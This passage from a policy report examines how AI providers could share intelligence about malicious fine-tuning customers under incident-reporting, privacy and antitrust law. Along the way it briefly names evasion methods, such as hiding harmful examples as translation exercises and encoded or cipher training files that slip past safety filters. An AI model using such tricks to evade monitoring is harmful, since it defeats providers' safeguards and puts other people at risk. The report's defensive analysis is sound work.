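The laws also tend to miss companies that fine-tune other developers' models. SB 53 covers developers that train models with enormous computing power, which probably leaves out a firm that only tunes smaller open-weight models. The EU's duty applies to the developer of the base model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

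According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the EU code must give downstream developers, users and others a clear way to report incidents to them. A cloud company that found a customer had abused a tuned model could use this channel to tell the model's developer. The developer's own report to the authorities must include the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The developer must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

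China's rules come closer to covering abusive customers. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, providers of generative AI must report user misuse and unlawful content to the authorities. That rule could apply to a customer who fine-tuned a model for fraud, even if no one died.

All these reports go to governments, and other providers rarely learn what is in them. California exempts them from its public records law. Its emergency office will publish annual summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated. A fine-tuning firm could learn from them that an incident had happened, but probably not how to prevent a similar one.

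A bill from US Senator Mark Warner, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would make more of this public by having the standards agency NIST collect voluntary reports of confirmed or suspected AI incidents and publish an anonymised database of them. The bill defines a security incident to include an event that materially increases someone's ability to manipulate an AI system and undermine its integrity. Successful malicious fine-tuning could arguably fit that definition, but a blocked fine-tuning job probably would not unless it exposed a weakness that others could exploit.

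The bill would also start a pilot programme to give AI companies government intelligence about threats to the supply chain of models the government buys. Only American companies that supply AI services to the federal government would be eligible, so a small fine-tuning firm without federal contracts would be excluded.

### What a usable case would contain

Today's reports explain who the actor was and what he wanted. To act on a fine-tuning case, another provider would need to know more about the job itself:

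- the base model and training method, and whether the service was the provider's own
- how the customer disguised the harmful examples, with a synthetic example if it is safe to publish
- which checks the job passed and which one finally caught it
- what the tuned model did that the original would not
- why the provider thinks the customer acted on purpose
- whether the account belonged to the customer or to a victim of theft
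- the dates, so that others know how far back to search

Most of these details are about the technique, so a provider could publish them without naming anyone. A company's lawyers would probably object most to publishing the third, because attackers would learn which checks they can already beat, and customers and regulators would learn that the service let something through. OpenAI gave only limited detail about its September distillation case and cited "security reasons" for withholding the rest.

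The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will withhold information if they expect sharing it to lead to a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or a lawsuit. It advises against any arrangement in which telling peers about a problem could accidentally create a duty to report it to a regulator. Few blocked fine-tuning jobs would count as incidents under current laws, so this shouldn't be much of a problem for them. A wider definition of an incident would change that, and a provider unsure of the rules might decide it is safest to close the account and say nothing.

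Anthropic and OpenAI already combine public reports with private sharing in cases of hacking and propaganda, so their investigators would know how to do the same for malicious fine-tuning. A provider could publish the general technique and give the working details only to vetted companies, but it would first need a fine-tuning case that someone had properly investigated.

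## Deciding what to do with a shared signal

When a provider shares a usable case, the recipient has to decide how to treat a customer who seems to match it. No provider appears to have published rules for making this decision about fine-tuning customers. The closest models are the child-safety exchange Lantern and the rules under which British and European financial firms share information about their customers.

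### After a match

Suppose one provider bans a customer for training a model to write phishing emails and shares the customer's card details through a private matching system. A month later, someone opens an account with a second provider and pays with the same card. The second provider's software finds the match and opens a case.

An investigator then reads the warning, including its date, the reason for the ban and how confident the sender was. She compares it with her own company's evidence, such as the training file, the safety tests and any conversations with the tuned model. She chooses a response, records her reasons and tells the sender what she found.

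A warning can also help the recipient interpret evidence it already has. In one Lantern case, Meta shared details of a suspected abuse network, and the payments company Block used them to find 18 connected Cash App accounts. According to the Tech Coalition, Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as related to abuse without Meta's information. An AI provider may find it just as hard to recognise a malicious training file that looks like a translation exercise until another provider explains the trick.

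### Why most matches would be false alarms

Malicious jobs are probably rare, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Nobody has published real figures, but suppose a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and 20 are malicious. A shared signal that catches half of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 10 malicious jobs and about 100 harmless ones.

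The signal then flags 10 malicious jobs and about 100 harmless ones (0.1% of 99,980). Only 10 of the roughly 110 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Malicious jobs | Share caught | False positive rate | True hits | False hits | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Half | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 20 | All | 0.1% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
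| 20 | Half | 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | Half | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 2 | Half | 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Catching every malicious job would less than double the share of flags that are correct, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to half. Providers could lower the false positive rate by requiring two details to match, such as a card and a company number. The Tech Coalition already wants Lantern's members to send several details about each offender, though mainly to make finding a match more likely.

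If the provider refused every flagged job automatically, it would turn away about 100 harmless jobs a month to stop 10 malicious ones. It is more practical to review all 110, which at an hour each would take roughly two thirds of one employee's time. A match should therefore trigger a review, and the reviewer should decide whether to refuse the job.

The provider can then rely mostly on its own evidence to decide which flagged jobs are malicious. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built caught 56.2% of malicious models at a 1% false positive rate. If it performed equally well on the 110 flagged jobs, it would catch five or six of the malicious ones and misidentify one harmless job as malicious, so about 85% of its findings would be right. It would miss four or five malicious jobs, so a clean audit alone shouldn't be enough to close a case.

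That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which they may not. If the first provider had banned a biology company because the agent misread the company's protein data, a second provider using the same agent would probably repeat the mistake and take the result as confirmation. The reviewer needs to know how the sender reached its conclusion, and should use a different kind of evidence where possible.

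European Union law will require banks to make their own similar assessment. From 10 July 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will let banks and other firms covered by money-laundering rules share information about higher-risk customers in formal partnerships. A bank may not refuse or drop a customer because of shared information that it hasn't assessed. If the information contributes to a refusal, the bank must record that it came from the partnership. Members may share findings produced by AI only if people adequately oversaw the process. This rule would also suit risk scores produced by an auditing agent.

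### Choosing a response

Providers have milder options than a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible responses to violations. For fine-tuning, a provider could use four steps, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before.

| What the review finds | Response | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| A match on one weak detail, such as a network address | Accept the job, but screen the file and the tuned model more closely | A short delay at most |
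| A match on a strong detail, such as a company number, but nothing wrong with the file | Check the customer's identity before training | Some time and paperwork |
| Harmful examples or a failed safety test, with the purpose unclear | Refuse to deploy this model and ask for an explanation | One lost job |
| The provider's own evidence that the customer meant to cause harm | Ban the customer | Loss of the service, unless an appeal succeeds |

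The provider treats the customer as an attacker only in the last step, and it should never take that step on another company's signal alone. In an emergency, for example if a file seems meant to help someone build a weapon, the provider could pause the job first, since a pause is easy to reverse, and review it within a day.

Providers should also keep a record of customers they have cleared. Otherwise, a harmless customer who shares a network address with an attacker would go through the same review with every new job.

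The sender needs to hear the outcome, because only the recipients can tell it how often its warnings are right. A short code would be enough, such as "confirmed", "no violation found" or "wrong person". In Lantern, 21 of 31 members reported outcomes in 2025, up from nine the year before, but many still reported them through an annual survey. The Tech Coalition plans to collect outcomes throughout the year, partly to see whether the signals are still useful. A fine-tuning exchange with few cases could ask recipients to report the outcome of each one.

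### Who gets flagged by mistake

Safety researchers who test defences against malicious fine-tuning may upload a published attack dataset, which would match a fingerprint list exactly. They could reduce the risk of being mistaken for attackers by telling the provider about their work in advance, although independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them.

Companies that moderate content need models that recognise violent or hateful text, so they train on examples of it. Microsoft's check has already blocked one organisation's job because of such examples, as Ayala described. That organisation could discuss the problem with Microsoft. If Microsoft had also sent the organisation's name to other providers, the organisation would have had to explain itself to companies it had never dealt with.

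Some people get flagged only because they share a network with an attacker or have an attacker's old phone number. Victims of identity theft are worse off, because the name, address and card on the list may be their own.

Marking such people as victims helps, but it can also cause trouble. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3140140* describes a complaint in which the credit agency Equifax suspected fraud and added a protective marker to a man's record in the Cifas database, which initially affected his ability to get a financial product. Cifas says its members will make extra checks on applications in a victim's name, and that some accept low-risk applications first and contact the person afterwards. An AI provider could similarly accept a small job while it confirms who the customer is.

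### How one mistake spreads

In its assessment of Lantern, BSR warned that if several companies acted on unsubstantiated signals, users could wrongly lose access to services across multiple platforms. Lantern's review rule is meant to prevent this, but BSR found that some participants might act on signals automatically.

One provider's mistake can also look like independent findings by several. Suppose provider A wrongly bans a customer and warns B. B closes the customer's account because of the warning and adds its own entry to the list. Provider C now sees two bans and reasonably finds them more convincing than one, though both depend on A's mistake. To prevent this, B should submit an entry only if it has its own evidence, and should say whether a warning prompted its investigation. The European Union's rules for banks address the same risk by requiring members to record where information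 came from and mostly forbidding them to pass it on.

Written rules may not stop members from automating decisions. Cifas' leaflet for consumers says that a member must investigate further and "must not simply reject" an application because of a match. But in a guest post published by Cifas (2018), an analyst at a company that sells fraud-checking software welcomed a rule change that let members decline applicants automatically. The rules may have changed again, or members may apply them differently. The analyst also asked how a company could show that a manual review would have reached the same decision. One way would be to have people review a random sample of the automatic refusals.

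### Notice, appeals and corrections

Anthropic reverses some of its account bans on appeal. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports a success rate of about 4% for the second half of 2024, when the company received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans.

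These bans cover every kind of violation, and few if any concern fine-tuning. The figures don't show how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed and a successful appeal doesn't always mean the ban was wrong. But if Anthropic had shared all those bans, it would have had to send 42,000 corrections in six months. Some valid bans would also mislead other companies. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, but doing so isn't evidence that someone would abuse a fine-tuning service.

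Anthropic requires users to log in with the banned account to appeal. That works for its own bans, but if a second provider turns a customer away at sign-up, the customer has no account there. A shared scheme would need an appeal form open to anyone it affects.

Customers can't appeal a shared record unless they know it exists. A Cifas member must tell customers in advance how it may share their data, and Cifas says a firm that declines someone should explain why on request and name the fraud prevention services it used. People can also get a free copy of their Cifas record.

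Even with these rights, people can take years to discover a record. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3104916* describes a man whom Santander refused a mortgage in 2017. When he was refused a phone contract in 2020, he asked Cifas for his data and traced the problem to a fraud marker from the bank. Appealing to the firm that filed the record may not be enough. In the Service's *DRN-5142306*, the lender Principality insisted its report was justified, and the ombudsman's investigator agreed. Principality removed the marker only after an ombudsman made further enquiries, and still maintained that it had been right to record it. AI providers have no equivalent ombudsman, so they would have to set up or pay for an independent reviewer.

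Corrections must reach every company that received the original warning. Lantern's members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. The Tech Coalition kept only the type of each signal and the date it was removed. Deleting the details protects privacy but makes it harder to find out later who acted on a mistaken signal. A fine-tuning exchange could keep a separate log of which companies opened each record. If the sender withdrew a record, the exchange would ask those companies to reconsider any decision based on it.

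Expiry dates would limit the damage from mistakes that nobody reports. Audits could find some of these mistakes by checking whether senders still have evidence for a sample of entries. BSR also recommended extra steps, such as an expert review or a checklist, before companies upload high-risk signals. An accusation against a named fine-tuning customer would be a good candidate for these steps.

### The case for secrecy

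Investigators have good reasons to keep a signal secret. A customer who learns about a match can delete files, switch to another stolen card or work out which detail gave him away. For the same reason, the EU regulation forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported him to the authorities or may be analysing his transactions for money laundering.

Customers can't challenge a record they don't know about, and a mistaken record may stay in place for years. Banks have supervisors who can inspect their decisions, so secrecy is less dangerous in banking than in a private arrangement among AI companies. Openness doesn't seem to have made Cifas, the British fraud database, useless. It gives people copies of their records after checking two proofs of identity, and still reports billions of pounds in prevented losses.

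Providers could delay notifying the customer for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while they investigate. They could then tell the customer that another company's information contributed to the decision, name the kind of abuse involved and explain how to appeal. They wouldn't have to reveal which detail matched or how the detector works. If the customer appealed, an independent reviewer could see the full evidence. OpenAI and Microsoft already tell customers which categories a failed job violated, so keeping the general reason secret would protect very little.

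### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for sharing personal data. It generally doesn't cover information about companies, so a company's registration number is easier to share than its owner's name or phone number.

The most likely legal basis for sharing the data is "legitimate interests". A provider would have to identify a genuine interest, show that sharing the data is necessary for it, and weigh it against the customer's interests and rights. Cifas relies on this basis for its database and notes that the GDPR names fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest. It concludes that the benefits to its members and the public outweigh the effects on the people listed, though it was assessing its own database.

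AI providers would have a good argument for sharing a customer's name if the customer used a stolen card or trained a model for fraud. The argument is weaker if the customer only removed a model's safeguards, because that isn't necessarily fraud or even a crime. A regulator might also question whether sharing the name was necessary if a description of the technique would let other providers stop the same attack.

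The GDPR generally requires companies to have specific legal authority to process data about criminal offences. The EU's money-laundering regulation gives banks that authority on several conditions, including that they keep allegations separate from convictions. AI providers have no such law, so an entry that describes a breach of the terms of service is safer than one that accuses the customer of a crime.

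Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing access to one fine-tuning service might not be significant enough, but exclusion from every major service could well be, especially for someone whose business depends on them. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. An exchange's risk scores for customers could count too if providers relied on them in the same way. Having a reviewer approve every match without looking at the evidence would not take the decision outside Article 22.

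The EU's data protection board (EDPB) and its anti-money-laundering authority are writing guidelines for banks on information-sharing partnerships, and they plan to consult the public in the first half of 2027. The guidelines won't apply to AI providers, but they should show which safeguards regulators expect.

### US limits on sharing customers' content

In the United States, the main obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* (2018). A provider covered by the Act may give another company customer records other than the contents of communications, but it may not knowingly share those contents with anyone unless an exception applies.

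It isn't certain that the Act covers AI services. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does and that prompts and answers are protected contents. She compares them to search queries and website forms, which courts have treated the same way. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a 2026 panel of privacy lawyers agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. Both discussions concern chats, while the table applies the Act's wording to fine-tuning, assuming that the Act covers the provider.

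| Information | Likely status | Sharing with another provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, network address | Customer record | Allowed |
| Training file, prompts and answers | Contents | Needs consent or another exception |
| Adapter | Arguably contents, because the provider computed it from the customer's file | Risky without consent |
| Fingerprint of the file | Unclear | Safer with consent |
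| General technique description | Probably neither, if it reveals nothing about a particular file | Probably allowed |

One exception lets a provider disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. A provider might use it to ask another company for help with an attack on its own service. The exception fits less well when the provider has already closed the account and only wants to protect its competitors.

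The Act is stricter about giving customer records to the government. A provider needs consent or a specific exception, such as an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Providers could therefore send customer records to a private centre more easily than to one run by the government. CISA 2015, the US law on sharing cyber threat information, may loosen some of these limits when it applies.

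A California appeal court made the position less certain in 2024, when it ruled in a murder case that the Act doesn't restrict Meta and Snap, because they can access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. The digital rights group EFF has asked the state's Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. If the reasoning stands, a provider that promises to use training files only for the customer's own job would be more likely to fall under the Act, and so have less freedom to share an attacker's file, than one that reserves the right to use the files for itself.

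### Promises to customers

Business customers often upload confidential data because the provider has promised to keep it private and not train its own models on it. A provider that sent a file to a competitor could break that promise even if privacy law allowed the transfer. Training a shared detector on the file might also break it, depending on the wording.

Tech Coalition rules allow a company to share a signal through Lantern only if the company's public terms and privacy policy permit sharing. AI providers could follow the same rule and state in their terms what they may share after confirming abuse, with whom and for how long. A specific clause could also help establish the consent that US law requires for sharing contents, although a court might not accept a clause buried in a long contract. Honest customers would probably object less to a clause limited to account details and the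 harmful examples than to one covering the whole file.

New terms wouldn't clearly apply to files that customers uploaded under the old ones. Providers could still describe the technique used in those files, as long as the description contains nothing from the customer's data.

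## Antitrust law and liability protection

Sharing threat intelligence raises concerns under antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, because competitors could use the same conversations to fix prices or shut others out of the market. In the United States, most sharing about malicious fine-tuning would probably be lawful, but the legal risk rises sharply once providers agree on what to do with the information.

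### Why rivals who talk face legal risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output are normally illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

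Public safety doesn't count for much in that weighing. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for less competition. AI providers therefore couldn't defend a restraint just by showing that it kept dangerous models away from criminals. A better defense would be to show that they hadn't restrained competition.

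Exchanging information can also create antitrust risk even without an explicit agreement. Felstead lists future prices, product strategies and data about particular customers as information that makes collusion easier. If two cloud companies know what each other's customers pay, neither has much reason to undercut the other. But a warning about an attack dataset needn't mention what the customer paid or planned to buy.

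The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue providers. Private plaintiffs bring most of the cases, and if they win, they can normally collect three times their losses.

### What courts have said about boycotts

A group boycott is an agreement among companies to refuse to deal with someone. The Supreme Court case closest to a shared ban list is *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). The guild's members made original women's clothing and refused to supply shops that also sold cheap copies of their designs. The guild told members which shops wouldn't cooperate and fined members that sold to them. The Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been even if copying the designs had been against the law.

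The victim doesn't have to be important either. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop alleged that a larger competitor next door had persuaded manufacturers and distributors not to supply it. The Court allowed the case to proceed even though the loss of one small shop would hardly have affected the market.

Later decisions were less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court said that the per se rule against boycotts applied mainly to firms with market power that cut off suppliers or customers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists,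 who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, still lost under the rule of reason.

Courts would probably be more lenient toward a joint refusal to serve a phishing gang, since the gang isn't a competitor and the refusal isn't meant to hurt one. But many customers of fine-tuning services are startups that sell their own AI products. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to refuse to serve one of these startups, a court could easily suspect the safety concern was an excuse.

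*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) also favours the providers. Cement makers had exchanged information about builders who abused their contracts by ordering more cement than a job needed, and about customers who were late in paying. The Supreme Court found this lawful, in part because each manufacturer still used its own judgement about whom to supply on credit. The case is a limited precedent for AI providers, because the builders were cheating the cement makers themselves, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model for fraud mostly harms other people.

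### From sharing a technique to refusing a customer

Sharing a description of an attack technique carries the least risk. If a provider tells its competitors that a customer hid harmful requests in a translation exercise, and explains how to find them, the competitors can improve their checks while still competing for every customer on price and quality. A plaintiff would probably have little to complain about unless the description also revealed an unreleased model or a launch date.

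An indicator, such as a banned customer's card number, is more sensitive because it concerns a particular customer. Providers that shared customers' names, spending and contract details could use them to divide up the market. They can reduce this risk by sharing only what another provider needs to find a match. Private set intersection, the cryptographic method for comparing lists, reduces the antitrust risk as well as protecting privacy, because neither company has to show its rival a list of current customers. Indicators also need to come with a reason and some evidence. Otherwise, a provider could use the exchange to damage a customer that was about to leave for a competitor.

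An agreement among providers to refuse the same customer carries by far the most antitrust risk, and it can exist without a contract. A membership rule that said "members shall not serve anyone on this list" would plainly be such an agreement. A court might also infer one from emails in which providers promise each other to close a customer's account, or complain that another provider hasn't.

Each provider should therefore decide for itself. Felstead notes that an agreement is the key element of a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. He cites the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* for the point that competitors don't violate Section 1 if they merely adapt to each other's behaviour without agreeing. If three providers receive a warning, examine their own evidence and each ban the customer, the customer is shut out just as in a boycott, but the providers are in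 a much better legal position.

To keep decisions about customers independent, each provider should write its own rules for bans, record its own reasons and remain free to keep the customer. When recipients report outcomes to the sender, they should leave out whether they refused the customer, so that nobody can use the reports to check whether every provider did.

### What the US agencies have said

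Companies had similar worries about sharing information on cyber threats, and in April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC tried to settle them with a joint statement. In the statement, quoted by Just Security, the agencies said they did not believe antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical data about threats is very different from prices and business plans.

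That reasoning fits technique descriptions and most indicators well. But the statement is about cybersecurity, and it only describes how two federal agencies expect to enforce the law. Private companies and states could still sue.

In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew more general guidance, their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines explained how the agencies would apply the rule of reason and described "safety zones" for collaborations very unlikely to do harm. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, so it wouldn't have helped the largest AI providers much. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), the agencies considered the guidelines outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing them.

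The agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines. Just Security reports that RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market think tanks urged them to cover cooperation on AI security. The agencies had issued nothing on such cooperation when Just Security published its article, after the July bill. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November.

Without waiting for new guidelines, providers can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the arrangement. Just Security objects that getting a letter often takes months, which is too long when researchers need to talk urgently. The objection is weaker for a permanent exchange with fixed rules, which would need only one letter, before it opened.

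The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also guarantees the rule of reason for certain joint ventures, and it can limit damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. Felstead thinks joint work on safety tests would often qualify. A project to build detectors for attack datasets might too, if the providers signed a contract. A ban list that required providers to refuse service wouldn't qualify, because the act excludes agreements that restrict whom members supply.

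### Does CISA 2015 cover malicious fine-tuning?

Congress went further than the agencies in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators, defensive measures or help with a threat "for cybersecurity purposes". The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists other protections, including one from liability for sharing that follows the act's rules. The liability protection could matter more to a provider than the antitrust exemption, since a customer whose details it shared might sue over privacy.

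The exemption has limits that are directly relevant to a ban list. According to the text on GovInfo, the government's document service, nothing in the act permits boycotts, or exchanges of price information or "customer lists". A list of banned customers isn't quite a customer list, because the provider no longer serves them, but a cautious lawyer would probably prefer warnings about individual cases to a long list of names.

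The act covers a fine-tuning case only if the case meets the definition of a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code (2020) defines this as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

A model trained to write malware or steal passwords fits fairly well, because the customer intends to attack other people's computers and the provider would share the warning to protect those computers. A model trained to run a romance scam fits badly, because the scammer persuades the victim to send money and doesn't need to break into a computer. Advice on making a biological weapon doesn't attack a computer either.

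Providers could argue that a customer who removes a model's safeguards has attacked the provider's system. The U.S. Code (2024) definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which seems to cover an encoded training file that gets past a filter. But the filter would have to count as a security control, and the customer's action as "unauthorized". It is much easier to argue that the action was unauthorized if the customer used a stolen card or API key than if they broke the rules on an account they paid for. The exclusion for violations of consumer terms may matter less, because fine-tuning customers often sign business terms.

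Opinions differ on how far the act applies to AI. Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that it already covers some sharing among AI developers, though he would still add an explicit exemption. Just Security says the act doesn't cover the current AI risks, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it doesn't specifically address AI. Whether it covers sharing about malicious fine-tuning probably depends on the crime involved, so a provider would have to sort its cases by crime before relying on the act.

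The act also requires companies to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. For example, a company could include the address from which a customer sent phishing emails, but should remove the names of the customer's colleagues.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress passed CISA 2015 with a ten-year term and has since extended it for short periods. The law lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). One extension ran to 30 September 2026 and the next to 11 December.

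As of 8 December 2026, CISA 2015 is in force but will lapse on 11 December unless Congress acts. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reports that the House has just introduced a spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law.

The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for the cyber information-sharing law to be renewed for several years, and industry groups want it renewed until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a provision about speech. The disagreement isn't mainly about whether companies should share threat information. Paul is giving up the chair, and Democrats take over the Senate next year, so a longer renewal may become easier.

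A lapse in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) would not make threat sharing illegal. The Sherman Act would still apply as it did before 2015, and according to Just Security, CISA 2015 may not have changed very much what antitrust law allowed. The act's main benefit was legal certainty, and losing that for a few weeks could lead a company's lawyers to switch off a threat feed. This is a good reason to design any exchange for intelligence about malicious fine-tuning so that it can operate without the act.

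### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill for AI that borrows much of its structure from CISA 2015. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let companies exchange information and assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It defines six kinds of risk:

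- a covered nation, or an organisation it controls, steals, distils, weaponises, trains or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
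- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, the bill doesn't depend on membership, so it would also protect specialist fine-tuning firms and small developers.

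The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so anyone could still sue, and the company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Other purposes could account for only an insubstantial part of its conduct. An earlier draft from the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead quotes, had no such requirement.

The bill's purpose requirement could make it harder to protect sharing about malicious fine-tuning. A fraudster's method of hiding harmful data might also work for someone who wants a biological weapon. If a provider shared the method only because of the weapons risk, the bill might protect it. If the provider also wanted to help others catch fraudsters, a plaintiff could argue that this was more than an insubstantial part of its purpose. If that argument succeeded, the provider would lose the bill's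 protection, though sharing the method would probably still be lawful under the rule of reason.

A company that receives information would have to use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. A provider might show a warning to its abuse investigators but not to its sales team. It could also log who opened each record, which would help it prove good faith.

Under the bill, the protection for sharing doesn't permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike CISA 2015, the bill doesn't mention customer lists, so it may leave more room to share indicators about customers. An agreement to refuse everyone on a ban list would still be as risky as it is now.

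The ban on boycotts applies to the clause on sharing information, while a separate clause protects agreements to delay or limit the release, development or use of AI. Providers might argue that jointly refusing to serve a customer who wants a nerve agent limits "use". They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. But relying on this argument would be unwise, because a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal and makes no exception for such refusals.

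The government could still ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their defence, and even companies acting in good faith if their cooperation was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

The bill also protects only against antitrust claims, including those under state laws that are consistent with federal antitrust law. If a provider wrongly told its competitors that a customer was building a weapon, the customer could still sue the provider for defamation or breach of contract. CISA 2015 has broader liability protection.

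### Which fine-tuning cases the laws would cover

The table applies the wording of CISA 2015 and the bill to typical cases. Courts could disagree with several of these readings.

| What the customer did | CISA 2015 | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model to write phishing emails that steal passwords | Probably covered, as a threat to the victims' systems | Apparently not covered |
| Trained a model to write malware | Probably covered | Depends on whether the malware is an "offensive cyber weapon", which the bill doesn't define |
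| Trained a model to run investment or romance scams | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Removed safeguards to get help with a biological weapon | Doubtful | Covered if the help is substantial |
| Trained a model for a covered nation's military | Covered if it is for hacking | Covered if the threat to national security is significant |
| Trained a model to make child sexual abuse images | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered |
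| Taught a model to answer harmful requests in code | Arguably covered, as a way to defeat a security control | Arguably covered, as a loss of the ability to monitor AI |
| Removed safeguards for no known purpose | Doubtful | Probably not covered |

The two laws would partly complement each other, since CISA 2015 fits attacks on computers and the bill fits weapons and foreign states. Neither fits ordinary fraud, which may well be the most common reason for malicious fine-tuning. Neither fits abuse imagery either, but providers already have NCMEC and Lantern for that.

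The bill's clause about losing the ability to monitor AI could arguably cover encoded training data. The clause seems aimed at loss of control, and *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, describes it in those terms. But the clause also mentions "evasive" and "malicious" activity, and a model that a customer has taught to communicate in cipher is harder for the provider to monitor. If courts accepted this reading, providers could share many evasion techniques without first proving which crime the customer had planned.

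The bill's supporters include Google, Health-ISAC and several AI safety groups. Members of both parties backed the U.S. House version, which went to the Judiciary Committee. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The argument about slowing AI down

The bill's prospects became tied to a much larger dispute in September. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow development together. He suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting to work on safety.

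Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. A court would have to decide whether a series of public statements amounts to an agreement.

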